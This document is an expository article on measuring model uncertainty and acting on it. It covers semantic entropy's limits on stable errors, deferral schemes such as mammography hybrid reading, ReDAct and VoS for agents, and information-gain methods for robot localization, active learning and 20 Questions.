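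The drop on MedicalQA may have come from giving the correctness probe too much weight. The combined score was trained on the same 700 questions as the probe, so the probe looked more reliable in training than it was on new questions. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this bias but expect it to be mild.

The correctness probe helped most where semantic entropy gave many answers the same score. On TriviaQA, a substantial share of Qwen's answers, both true and false, had a semantic entropy at or near zero. Phillips and colleagues call the false ones confidently wrong. The probe gave these true and false answers a wide range of scores and often ranked the false ones as riskier.

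Answers with equal scores limit how cautious a system can be. Suppose 60 of 150 answers have zero entropy and 12 of those 60 are false. No threshold can separate these 12 from the other 48, so the strictest system that answers anything accepts all 60 and has an error rate of 20 percent. A looser threshold adds answers with higher entropy, which are usually riskier. If the target error rate is 10 percent, the system has to abstain on everything.

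Phillips and colleagues found that with entropy-based scores, Ministral's error rate on BioASQ stayed above 15 percent unless the system answered very few questions. Thresholds chosen for stricter targets missed them by a wide margin on the test questions. Adding the correctness probe lowered this minimum error rate. Over targets from 5 to 30 percent, the average gap between target and actual error rate fell from 10.0 to 6.9 percentage points for the entropy probe, but only from 7.1 to 6.1 for sampled semantic entropy.

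### Why a stable false belief passes

Semantic entropy measures inconsistency, so it can flag errors only to the extent that a model's false answers vary more than its true ones. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is 0 bits, the same as if it had named Canberra every time. Taking more samples doesn't help if the model keeps giving the same false answer, because the entropy stays at 0.

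This puts a ceiling on AUROC. Let *s* be the share of false answers whose samples all fall into one group. Each of these has the lowest possible score, so it can at best tie with a true answer, and AUROC counts a tie as one half. Even if the score ranked every other false answer perfectly,

$$\text{AUROC}\le 1-\frac{s}{2}$$

If half of the false answers have zero entropy, AUROC can't exceed 0.75. By the same formula, Qwen's AUROC of 0.844 on TriviaQA implies that at most 31 percent of its false answers there had zero entropy.

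TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, so it should elicit many stable errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) tested semantic entropy on it with four models and found AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.60, barely better than guessing. Correctness probes on the same models reached 0.80 to 0.94. Excluding Mistral-7B, the gap was largest for Qwen2-7B, at 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.94 for the probe.

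The gap overstates what a probe would add in practice. The probes were given answers from the data set rather than the models' own, so they can distinguish a true answer from a false one to the same question, whereas semantic entropy gives one score per question. The probes also generalised poorly. When Cho and colleagues trained them on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on three other question sets, average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across models. Training on several sets together raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models.

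The advantage of reading activations also largely disappeared on ordinary questions. On three standard sets, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 with Qwen2-7B, and a method based on activations scored 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA, P(True) scored 0.48 and the activation method scored 0.93. Cho and colleagues explain that on misconceptions, output probabilities reflect which answer the model favors, not whether that answer is correct.

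### Larger and newer models

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, September 2026), a paper from the bank BNY, tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 on seven tasks with 30 to 200 examples each. Among the questions with false answers, the share whose samples all fell into a single group ranged from 39 percent on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99 percent on summaries of invented financial texts. By the formula above, these shares limit AUROC to 0.805 on AmbigQA and 0.505 on the summaries.

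Semantic entropy can also be high when a model's answers are all correct. In AmbigQA, the accepted answers to a question about how many people sit on a jury in a criminal trial include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction, so a model that varies among these has high semantic entropy without making an error.

GPT-5.4 is a 2026 model, although OpenAI has since released stronger ones that Pawar and colleagues didn't test. Its AUROC figures were:

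| Task | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Questions on long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
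| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

In tests by Pawar and colleagues, semantic entropy did no better than guessing on four of seven tasks. But they grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough, rather than checking for entailment. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an answer's meaning. Two answers that differ only in a year or a digit can have very similar embeddings, so this method may merge answers that an entailment check would keep apart.

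Results from the graded score suggest that this happened on some tasks. The score uses the same similarities without grouping the answers. It scales the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix to add up to one, treats them as probabilities and takes their entropy. Two answers with a similarity of 0.98 would form a single group with 0 bits, but the graded score gives them 0.08 bits. For GPT-5.4, keeping these small differences, which grouping had discarded, raised AUROC from 0.492 to 0.750 on the financial summaries and from 0.500 to 0.774 on the cheques. On the finance and law questions and on SQuAD, the graded score was still close to guessing, so crude grouping probably doesn't explain those failures.

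Token probabilities can carry information even when all the answers agree. For GPT-5.4, the token confidence score measures how much the average token log-probability varies across the sampled answers. It beat semantic entropy on all seven tasks, though only by 0.007 on AmbigQA. The result for long documents comes from 30 examples, and the order reverses when the researchers pool the test predictions before calculating AUROC. Across all the models, false answers that kept the same meaning in every sample could also have confident tokens. Among answers whose samples all fell into a single group, 21 to 56 percent of the false ones, depending on the task, had a lower token-based score than the median true one.

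Making the models' answers more random by raising the sampling temperature didn't solve the problem either. On HotpotQA, it reduced the share of questions with a single group of answers from 89 to 79 percent, but it didn't consistently improve error detection across the tasks. Some of the extra variation is unrelated to whether the answer is true.

Pawar and colleagues also trained classifiers on token probabilities and semantic measures together. These classifiers, which need labelled examples from the task, had the best or joint best AUROC in 11 of 26 combinations of model and task, while purely semantic scores led in one. On every task, the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with that of at least one other method, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

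### The errors it was built to catch

Farquhar and colleagues proposed semantic entropy for detecting only one type of error, false answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib acts on may give the correct answer, KRAS G12C, on one run and KRAS G12D on the next. They exclude errors learned from false training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and falsehoods that training has rewarded. They also state that the method doesn't guarantee factual answers. They would therefore expect a low score on TruthfulQA.

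They also call their AUROC figures a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors, because the tests counted every kind of error. This is plausible, but the tests can't confirm it because they didn't label which errors were arbitrary. The defence also does little to help someone deciding whether to trust a single answer, since stable errors do as much harm as arbitrary ones. For that person, the value of a low semantic entropy depends on how many of the model's false answers are stable.

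In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues took factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, then rephrased them and varied the instructions and sampling settings. With about ten rephrasings, at least one attempt gave the right answer for 62 percent of the errors. Another 36 percent stayed wrong throughout, and in the remaining 2 percent the model never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once. Most errors were sensitive to details that shouldn't matter, which supports the focus on arbitrary errors, although a single right answer among many attempts was enough for an error to count as sensitive.

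Semantic entropy can still flag an error that persists through every rephrasing of a question, because a model that lacks a fact may invent a different answer each time. That may be why seven uncertainty-based detectors, which did not include semantic entropy, missed persistent errors about as often as other errors (34 and 36 percent).

When one of the instructions invited the models to say "I don't know", the model expressed uncertainty at least once in most of the cases that had previously stayed wrong throughout, and the share of persistent, confident errors fell from 36 to 4 percent. On average, the detectors missed half of the remaining errors, though this varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. The average suggests that errors that remain after a model has had the chance to admit ignorance are especially hard to detect from its uncertainty.

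## When should a case go to a person or a stronger model?

A system that *defers* passes the case to a person or another model, which can also be wrong, while a system that abstains gives no answer. How much deferring helps therefore depends on how much better the other decision-maker is on that case, and the model's own entropy doesn't measure this.

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and asking an expert costs 0.05. Two cases, each with two possible labels, might look like this:

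| Case | Chance the model is right | Chance the expert is right | Entropy, bits | Cost of answering | Cost of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Case A might be a scan so blurred that nobody can read it well. The expert is only 2 percentage points more accurate than the model on it, which doesn't justify the penalty of 0.05 for deferring. Deferring case B reduces the expected loss by 0.14, so only B is worth deferring, although A has the higher entropy.

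No entropy threshold can defer B without also deferring A. A threshold can defer neither case (total cost 0.60), only A (0.63) or both (0.49). Deferring only B would cost 0.46. A threshold on the top probability has the same problem, since the two scores rank two-outcome predictions identically.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule compares the model's chance of error with a fixed penalty for abstaining. With deferral, the penalty varies from case to case, because it includes the expert's own chance of error. Write *k* for the cost of asking and *a*(*x*) for the chance that the expert is right on input *x*. Answering costs 1 − *p*_max(*x*) on average and deferring costs *k* + 1 − *a*(*x*), so the system should defer when

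$$a(x)-k>p_{\max}(x)$$

If the expert is equally accurate on every case, the left side is constant and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. For two-label problems, an entropy threshold is then as good as any other rule. The threshold goes wrong when the expert's accuracy varies, as it does between A and B.

*Learning to defer* trains a system to make this comparison. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, cite a 2020 paper by Mozannar and Sontag for the framework. The system has a classifier *h* and a deferral rule *r*, where *r*(*x*) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers. With *y* for the true label and *m* for the expert's answer, the objective is to minimise

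$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]+r(x)\big(k+\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\big)\Big]$$

The first term counts the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps. The second adds the asking cost and the expert's errors on the cases it passes on. Minimising the sum separately for each input gives the inequality above. Because the classifier's errors on the cases it passes on don't count, a small model can give up accuracy on cases the expert handles well if this improves its accuracy on the rest. The error count has no useful gradient for training a neural network, so engineers minimise a smooth substitute.

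An entropy threshold can be set without any information about the expert, but learning to defer requires the expert's answers on many training cases. Those answers can be expensive to collect, and a small sample is of little use when the expert's advantage is small. With 100 past cases like A, the standard error of the expert's estimated accuracy would be about 5 percentage points, more than twice the actual advantage. If the hospital hires a different radiologist, it has to collect new answers.

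### Breast screening in the Netherlands

In the Dutch breast screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. In a study published in *Radiology* in August 2025, Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and her colleagues examined whether AI could decide some cases alone. According to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the journal's publisher, RSNA, they used 41,469 exams of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. Screening had found 332 cancers, and another 34 had appeared between screening rounds (interval cancers).

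The AI system gives each exam a malignancy score and an uncertainty value. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, two radiologists read the exam as usual. Otherwise the AI decides alone, and recalls the woman for further tests if the malignancy score is above a second threshold. The researchers set both thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half, which included none of the same women. According to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary of the paper, they looked for thresholds that sent the fewest exams to radiologists without detecting fewer cancers or recalling more women than double reading.

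The summary also gives results for two simpler strategies:

| Strategy | Exams read by radiologists | Recalls per 1,000 exams | Cancers detected per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| AI decides when uncertainty is low | 61.9% | 23.7 | 6.6 |
| Radiologists read only the highest AI scores | 91.1% | similar | similar |
| AI decides every exam | 0% | 52.8 | similar |

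The AI would have decided 381 of every 1,000 exams without a radiologist. About 4.5 of those decisions would have been recalls, or 19 percent of all the recalls. The rest would have been dismissals, which account for almost all of the saved work.

The AI was better at telling exams with cancer from exams without it on those classed as certain (AUROC 0.96) than on those classed as uncertain (0.87). The comparison with radiologists matters more for deferral. At the same false-alarm rate as the radiologists, the AI found 85.4 percent of the cancers in the certain group and the radiologists found 88.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In the uncertain group, the AI found fewer cancers than the radiologists did. High uncertainty therefore tended to mark exams on which the radiologists had a real advantage, as in case B.

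The researchers judged each pair of thresholds by the detection and recall rates of the whole workflow, so the radiologists' accuracy also influenced the thresholds. This approach falls between a plain entropy threshold and learning to defer, because the score depends only on the model but the cut-off depends on what happens to the cases the model passes on.

### The entropy score and the missed cancer

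The researchers compared eight uncertainty metrics. Their system marks suspicious regions in the images, uses a neural network to estimate the chance that each region is malignant, and combines the regions into a score from 1 to 100 for the whole exam. The metrics used either the predicted probability directly or dropout sampling, and covered either the most suspicious region or all regions. Three metrics reduced the workload while maintaining detection and recall, and the best was the entropy of the mean malignancy probability for the most suspicious region.

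The published uncertainty values don't match the binary entropy of the exam scores. Exams with scores of 30, 40 and 44 have uncertainty values of 0.57, 0.86 and 0.98, but probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.44 have entropies of 0.88, 0.97 and 0.99 bits. The values probably differ because the entropy describes one region and the score describes the whole exam. If the published values are in bits, the mean probabilities for the three regions would be about 0.13, 0.28 and 0.42.

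Verboom, Kroes and colleagues (2024) used a measure of this kind in an earlier study from the same group, *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification*. They ran a network repeatedly on each region while randomly varying the network's depth, then took the entropy of the average output, which measures total uncertainty. They compared this with the variance of the outputs, which measures only how much the runs disagree. At the radiologists' rate of false alarms, the network found 92.1 percent of malignant regions overall. It found 97.1 percent among the half of the regions with the lowest entropy and 96.9 percent among the half with the lowest variance, so the two measures were about equally useful for this task.

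In the 2025 study, the exams with scores of 40 and 44 both showed invasive cancers that the AI would have dismissed on its own. The hybrid strategy would have sent both to radiologists because their entropy was high. The exam with a score of 30 was from a 52-year-old woman with ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue. At the original screening, one radiologist had judged the breast normal and the other had found it suspicious, and the programme recalled her after arbitration. The AI's entropy for her exam was 0.57, which counted as certain, so the hybrid strategy would not have recalled her. Hers was the only cancer found at screening that the AI would have confidently dismissed.

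The entropy covers only the classification of regions. If the first step fails to mark a cancer, the network never assesses it, and the exam can still count as certain.

The study was retrospective, so no radiologist worked under the new arrangement. Radiologists who see only the uncertain exams might read them differently than they would in the usual mix. The researchers also didn't measure reading time, and reading 38 percent fewer exams might not save 38 percent of the hours, since the remaining exams may take longer. All the images came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. In an interview with AJMC (2025), a medical publisher, Verboom said the figures probably wouldn't apply directly to countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each exam. She has called for further research, ideally a prospective trial.

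### Passing single steps to a larger model

A mammogram requires one decision, but an agent (a language model that acts in an environment to complete a task) may make fifty in a row, and a bad one can spoil all the later ones. ReDAct, a system Piatrashyn and colleagues published in April 2026, uses two models. A small, cheap model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. If the uncertainty of that action is above a threshold, a larger model reasons from scratch and its action replaces the proposal.

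They tested three uncertainty scores, all based on the token probabilities of the proposed action, so none requires repeated sampling:

- *sequence probability*: the probability of the whole action text
- *perplexity*: the exponential of the average surprise per token, measured in nats
- *mean token entropy*: the average entropy of the model's distribution over the next token

ReDAct uses only the uncertainty of an agent's action, not of the reasoning before it. This choice is based on a test in which the small model Qwen3-80B ran 100 episodes of ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. GPT-5.2 judged each of the 2,411 steps and labelled 856 incorrect. Mean token entropy separated correct from incorrect steps with an AUROC of 0.710 when calculated on the action, but only 0.596 when calculated on the reasoning. For sequence probability, the AUROCs were 0.704 and 0.682.

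The engineer sets a budget for the average number of calls to the large model per episode, and the method picks the threshold that comes closest to it on the same 100 episodes. The procedure doesn't measure how much better the large model would do at a given step. The small model ran those episodes alone. Once the large model intervenes, the agent reaches different situations with different uncertainty values, so the actual number of calls deviates slightly from the budget.

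With about 15 percent of the steps deferred, ReDAct matched the large model's performance. These are the success rates over 400 ALFWorld episodes, with Qwen3-80B as the small model and perplexity as the score:

| Large model | Small model alone | Random deferral | ReDAct | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 77.0% | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-480B | 68.3% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 79.3% |

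Random deferral with the same call budget achieved about 70 percent of the improvement. Perplexity added 3.8 and 3.0 percentage points, which is not much more than the statistical uncertainty in these rates. The pattern was similar in MiniGrid, a set of navigation puzzles. Qwen3-80B solved 85.5 percent of the episodes alone, 93.0 percent with random deferral to GPT-5.2, and 95.0 percent with deferral by perplexity. Most of the benefit came from consulting the larger model at all, and the evidence that uncertainty helps choose when to consult it is weaker.

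Piatrashyn and colleagues report much lower costs than with the large model alone. The saving depends on the two models' prices, because the small model runs at every step, including those it defers. If a step costs ten times as much with the large model, deferring 15 percent of the steps brings the total to 25 percent of the cost of using the large model throughout (10 percent for the small model and 15 percent for the large one). If a step costs only twice as much, the total rises to 65 percent. Both figures assume that the number of steps stays the same.

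*Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, July 2026) describes ReDAct's threshold as heuristic and replaces it with a statistical test. The method runs whole episodes with deferral switched on for each candidate setting, and accepts a setting only if the tests support both a minimum average reward and a maximum rate of deferral. If future episodes come from the same source, an accepted setting meets both limits with a chosen probability, which was 90 percent in the paper's experiments. If no setting passes, the agent never defers. This meets the limit on deferral but not the minimum reward, so an agent that performs too badly to pass gets no help.

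They also found that long reasoning can interfere with deferral. If the small model keeps reasoning after settling on a poor action, its probability for that action can rise, so the perplexity falls below the threshold and the agent acts instead of deferring. Their system uses a probe on the model's activations to stop the reasoning once the intended action has stabilised. This cut reasoning by 43 to 65 percent on three of the four benchmarks, compared with systems that only deferred.

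### From single steps to whole runs

Even perfectly calibrated confidence at each step is a poor guide to whether the whole task will succeed. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a calibrated 90 percent chance of being right, and one wrong step ruins the task. If the errors are independent, the agent succeeds in 35 percent of runs. If they always occur together, perhaps because the agent has misread the instructions, it succeeds in 90 percent of runs. If every run contains exactly one error, it never succeeds.

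*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, August 2026) makes this point formally and shows on real runs that errors at different steps are linked. It proposes measuring calibration at several checkpoints during a run, by comparing the estimated chance of success at each checkpoint with how often such runs succeed. In tests on four models, with runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

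Combining all the checkpoints also hid overconfidence late in the runs. For example, if agents state 70 percent confidence throughout, but succeed 80 percent of the time from early checkpoints and 60 percent from an equal number of late ones, the combined figures look perfectly calibrated. An engineer who relied on them would set the threshold too low for the late steps, when the least time is left to recover.

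Lin and colleagues argue that an agent should ask for help when help would change the outcome, rather than whenever failure is likely. This is the same condition as in learning to defer, applied to a sequence of steps.

### Where help changes the outcome

In *From Uncertainty to Action* (October 2026), Li, Duan and colleagues tested the condition directly. They recorded 1,864 runs by two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and coding tasks that operate simulated apps (AppWorld). For every step except the last, they replayed the run up to that step, gave the agent help, and let it finish. They repeated this with each of four kinds of help: a prompt to reflect on the goal, feedback from a critic, an action written by a stronger model, and advice based on past failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings, or 44 per run.

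If *S* is the final score of a run *τ*, the effect of help of type *m* after step *t* is

$$\Delta_m(\tau,t)=S(\tau^{m,t})-S(\tau)$$

where *τ*^(*m*,*t*) is the run with the intervention. The effect is positive if the help rescues a failing run. For a run that would have succeeded anyway it can only be zero or negative.

The researchers calculated 14 uncertainty scores at every step, including token entropy, sequence probability and P(True). They left out semantic entropy and other scores that need several samples per step. On AppWorld, the scores carried some information about which runs would fail. A classifier that used all 14 scores over a completed run detected failures with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen.

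Uncertainty was a poor guide to where in a failing run help would be most useful. Li and colleagues ranked the steps within each failing run by uncertainty and by the measured effect of help. For advice based on past failures, the best score was P(True), with a median rank correlation of only 0.15. For every score, the correlation was negative in at least a quarter of the runs. The scores that best detected failing runs were not the best at finding useful steps, and for Qwen, the scores' rankings on these two tasks had a correlation of −0.41. P(True) was one of the weakest detectors of failure for Gemma, and for Qwen its AUROC was 0.44, worse than guessing. Yet for both models and all four kinds of help, the step it ranked highest was the best place to intervene more often than a random step was.

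The right moment to intervene also depends on the kind of help available. The four kinds of help could rescue moderately similar sets of runs, but the rankings of steps within a run for different kinds of help had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.19. A stronger model may save the task at a step where a prompt to reflect would do nothing.

Unnecessary help can lower an agent's performance. On AppWorld, intervening at a random step of a successful run lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, depending on the kind of help. Gemma completes 69 percent of its AppWorld tasks unaided. If every run received the most harmful kind of help, that help would have to rescue 31 percent of the failing runs to offset the harm to the successful ones. An agent that asks whenever it is uncertain can therefore do worse than one that never asks, even if the help is free.

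Li and colleagues used the recorded endings to train a system called VoS (value of steering), which estimates the effect of help from all 14 scores and the step number. It intervenes only when the estimate is high enough, with a threshold that limits how many successful runs it disturbs. These are its results when it acts during a run, next to those of ReDAct's rule, in percent on each benchmark's own measure:

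| Benchmark | Agent | No help | ReDAct | VoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Gemma | 69.0 | 69.4 | 73.6 |
| | Qwen | 65.5 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 74.5 | 76.1 | 82.6 |
| | Qwen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop | Gemma | 66.7 | 68.6 | 72.6 |
| | Qwen | 62.5 | 64.2 | 65.6 |

VoS scored higher than ReDAct in all six settings, by an average of 3.4 points. The comparison may understate ReDAct's performance, because the main experiments allow only one intervention per run, while the original system defers many steps. For Qwen on ALFWorld, a policy that always intervened scored 69.0, close to both systems. Choosing when to intervene matters less when an agent fails in almost half of its runs, because there are fewer successful runs that an intervention could spoil.

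The advantage of VoS comes from training on measured effects, which take a lot of work to collect. The researchers had to simulate an average of 44 extra endings per run, using simulators they could reset to any earlier step. An agent that sends real emails or spends real money can't replay its actions, so engineers would have to train a system like VoS in simulation and hope that its estimates still hold in use.

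## How does a system choose the action that should teach it most?

Besides asking a stronger model for help, an uncertain system can run a test, move a sensor or ask the user a question. Many systems choose among these actions by their expected information gain. As in the blood test example, the system calculates each action's gain by simulating the possible observations, updating on each and averaging the resulting entropies. It then subtracts a penalty for the time, money or effort the action takes, and chooses the action with the highest score.

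Write *C*(*a*) for the cost of action *a*, and *x* for an observation. The rule is then

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\Big[H(Y)-\sum_x p(x\mid a)\,H(Y\mid x,a)-\beta\,C(a)\Big]$$

where *β* is the number of bits that one unit of cost has to buy before the action is worth taking. For example, suppose a robot in a corridor has narrowed down its position to two places that look alike, each with a probability of 0.5. It can roll forward, or enter one of two offices and try to recognise the furniture. With *β* at 0.02 bits per metre, the scores are:

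| Action | Chance of recognising the place | Expected gain, bits | Distance, metres | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll forward | no better than guessing | 0 | 1 | −0.02 |
| Enter the near office | 90% | 0.53 | 6 | 0.41 |
| Enter the far office | 99% | 0.92 | 30 | 0.32 |

The robot should enter the near office. If *β* were 0.01, the far office would score 0.62 and the near one 0.47, so the robot should enter the far one instead. Engineers have to set *β* themselves, because probability theory doesn't determine how to weigh metres against bits.

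### A robot that does not know where it is

In *Active Markov Localization for Mobile Robots*, Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1998) applied this rule to a real robot. The robot had a map of an office floor and a ring of 24 ultrasound sensors, but no information about its position on the map.

The robot's belief is a probability for every combination of position and heading, on a grid with cells 10 to 15 centimetres wide and headings 1 or 2 degrees apart. At the start, all combinations are equally probable. When the robot moves, the program shifts the probabilities in the direction of travel and blurs them slightly because wheels slip. When a sensor returns a distance, the program updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. After the robot has travelled a few metres in a corridor, most of the probability is usually concentrated in a few places that look alike.

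A robot in a corridor seldom learns anything from a command such as "move 1 metre forward", so Fox and colleagues let it choose among distant target points, each treated as a single action. Each target is defined relative to the robot, for example 9 metres back and 4 metres to the left. Since the robot doesn't know where it is, the same target could be inside an office or behind a wall. The program therefore averages over the robot's belief about its position to get the probability that an obstacle blocks each point, and finds the route with the lowest expected cost. A target that is probably behind a closed door gets a high cost.

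In one run, the robot first moved randomly for about ten metres, which left six likely positions. It then chose to go to the end of the corridor, which was easy to reach and would rule out some of them. Two positions remained, and nothing else in the corridor could distinguish them. The expected gain was now high only inside the offices, so the robot went through an open door, recognised the room by its furniture and determined its position.

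The robot found its position in all of more than 20 runs with the entropy rule, but in none of 10 runs with random wandering or wall following. This comparison overstates the rule's advantage, because the wandering routines couldn't steer through narrow doors into the offices, which held the furniture that distinguished the two ends of the floor.

A second experiment gives better evidence, because the robot followed the same path under both methods and only how it chose sensors differed. It drove up and down a symmetrical corridor, reading one sensor at a time. The only landmark was a box that ultrasound could detect and the more accurate laser could not. Over 12 runs with ultrasound alone, the position error fell significantly faster when the robot chose the sensor by expected entropy than when it chose at random. With the laser alone, choosing by expected entropy gave no advantage, since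 no reading could distinguish the two ends of the corridor.

With both kinds of sensor available, the robot that used the rule became certain of its true position in under 400 seconds. The robot that chose at random never became certain during the experiment. The recorded readings show that the first robot did better because it used ultrasound mainly to check for the box, both at the box's actual position and at the mirror-image spot, and chose the laser almost everywhere else. This division follows from the gain calculation and a model of each sensor's errors, rather than from explicit programming.

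### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, the action is requesting a label for one input from a pool. BALD picks the input whose label should reveal most about the model's parameters, while expected predictive information gain (EPIG) picks the one whose label should reveal most about future predictions.

A label can be informative but irrelevant. Suppose a hospital that treats only adults has a pool of scans that also includes children. The model doesn't know whether a certain faint shadow indicates pneumonia in children, or whether it does in adults. Both questions are at even odds, and the answer to one says nothing about the other. Labels for the children's scans always follow the underlying rule, and labels for the adults' scans follow it 90 percent of the time. The two scores, in bits, are:

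| Scan to label | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|
| A child's | 1.00 | 0 |
| An adult's | 0.53 | 0.32 |

BALD selects the child's scan, whose label would completely resolve one of the model's two uncertainties but would not help with any future patient. EPIG selects the adult's scan, though it scores that scan lower than BALD does because the next adult's label will also be noisy.

To define EPIG, Bickford Smith and colleagues draw a target input *x*\* at random from the inputs the model will have to predict. The score of a candidate *x* is the mutual information between its label *y* and the target's label *y*\*, averaged over many such targets:

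$$\text{EPIG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[I(y;y_*\mid x,x_*)\big]$$

An ensemble can supply the estimate without retraining. Suppose half of the networks give pneumonia a probability of 0.9 for both the candidate and the target, and the other half give 0.1 for both. The chance that both labels are positive is then 0.41, compared with 0.25 if the labels were independent, so knowing one label helps predict the other. If each half were instead evenly split between 0.9 and 0.1 on the target, the chance would be 0.25 and the score would be zero, even though the networks would disagree just as much about the candidate.

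Bickford Smith and colleagues compared the two scores on problems of increasing difficulty. On a simple two-dimensional task with a pool of 100,000 inputs, BALD did much worse than random choice over 100 runs, while EPIG remained effective. On three standard data sets (telescope readings, satellite images and speech), each tested with a random forest and a neural network, EPIG matched or beat BALD.

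EPIG outperformed BALD by the most in a test with handwritten digits. The model only had to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits, and any other digit received the label "neither". BALD requested labels for digits that the task didn't involve. EPIG also did better when the pool contained no irrelevant examples, though by less. It kept its advantage when the researchers withheld the true target inputs and had it draw targets from the pool instead, as most engineers would have to do.

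Those experiments used small models and at most 300 labels, so they don't show how large the advantage would be for a modern image classifier. But the results are consistent with a 2021 study that Bickford Smith and colleagues cite, in which Siddharth Karamcheti and others tested BALD on questions about photographs. BALD did no better than random choice until the researchers removed a substantial part of the pool. Later work on language models has also adopted the principle of measuring information about outputs instead of parameters.

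### Language models that ask questions

A language model that has to find out what a user wants can treat each possible question as an action. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, tested this on the game of 20 Questions, in which a player identifies a hidden animal, celebrity or thing by asking yes-or-no questions. At each turn, their method does the following:

1. *Collect possible answers.* The model lists people, animals or things that fit the replies so far, and the program checks each against the whole history.
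2. *Propose questions.* The model writes a varied set of questions that should divide the list roughly in half.
3. *Estimate the gain.* For each question and each item on the list, the model gives the probability of a "yes". These probabilities are enough to calculate the gain.
4. *Ask the best question*, and add the reply to the history.

The gain is the entropy of the reply minus the average entropy that would remain if the hidden item were known. This is the same shortcut as in the blood test example, and it means that the program never has to measure entropy over the items themselves. Suppose the model knows that the hidden person is a man born in the 20th century. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the calculation with these values, in bits:

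| Question | Entropy of the reply | Average entropy if the person were known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The reply to the question about metal is uncertain, but it would be just as uncertain if the model knew who the person was. Several earlier methods assumed that the hidden item determines every reply, so they calculated the information gain as the entropy of the reply alone. They would rate this question almost as highly as the one about Europe.

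The check against the history in the first step matters because language models do not reliably account for earlier replies. GPT-4o-mini included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks in its list even though earlier replies had established that the person was male and often associated with civil rights. The program uses the model to estimate how probable each earlier reply would be if the answer were Rosa Parks, and removes her because "male" would be very improbable. Names that pass stay on the list for the next turn. The program also removes duplicates and gives the remaining names equal probability, because the model's output otherwise concentrates on a few famous people.

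Choudhury and colleagues ran 100 games per category with each of six models, including GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. A second copy of the model knew the hidden item and gave the replies. Averaged over the six models, the success rates were:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks whatever it likes | 35.8% | 28.2% | 27.0% |
| Model reasons before it asks | 43.7% | 41.2% | 33.7% |
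| Model picks from BED-LLM's proposed questions | 50.2% | 35.3% | 30.2% |
| BED-LLM without the check against earlier replies | 33.3% | 29.3% | 17.8% |
| BED-LLM with the entropy of the reply as its score | 76.2% | 54.7% | 42.0% |
| BED-LLM | 85.5% | 74.3% | 52.3% |

BED-LLM had the highest rate in all 18 combinations of model and category. Without the check, it did slightly worse overall than a model that simply asked questions, so an exact gain calculation is of little use when the beliefs behind it contradict what the user has said. Using the full gain instead of the entropy of the reply added 13 percentage points on average. BED-LLM still beat simple prompting when a different model gave the replies. All six models date from 2024, though, and the far stronger models that now exist may need less help.

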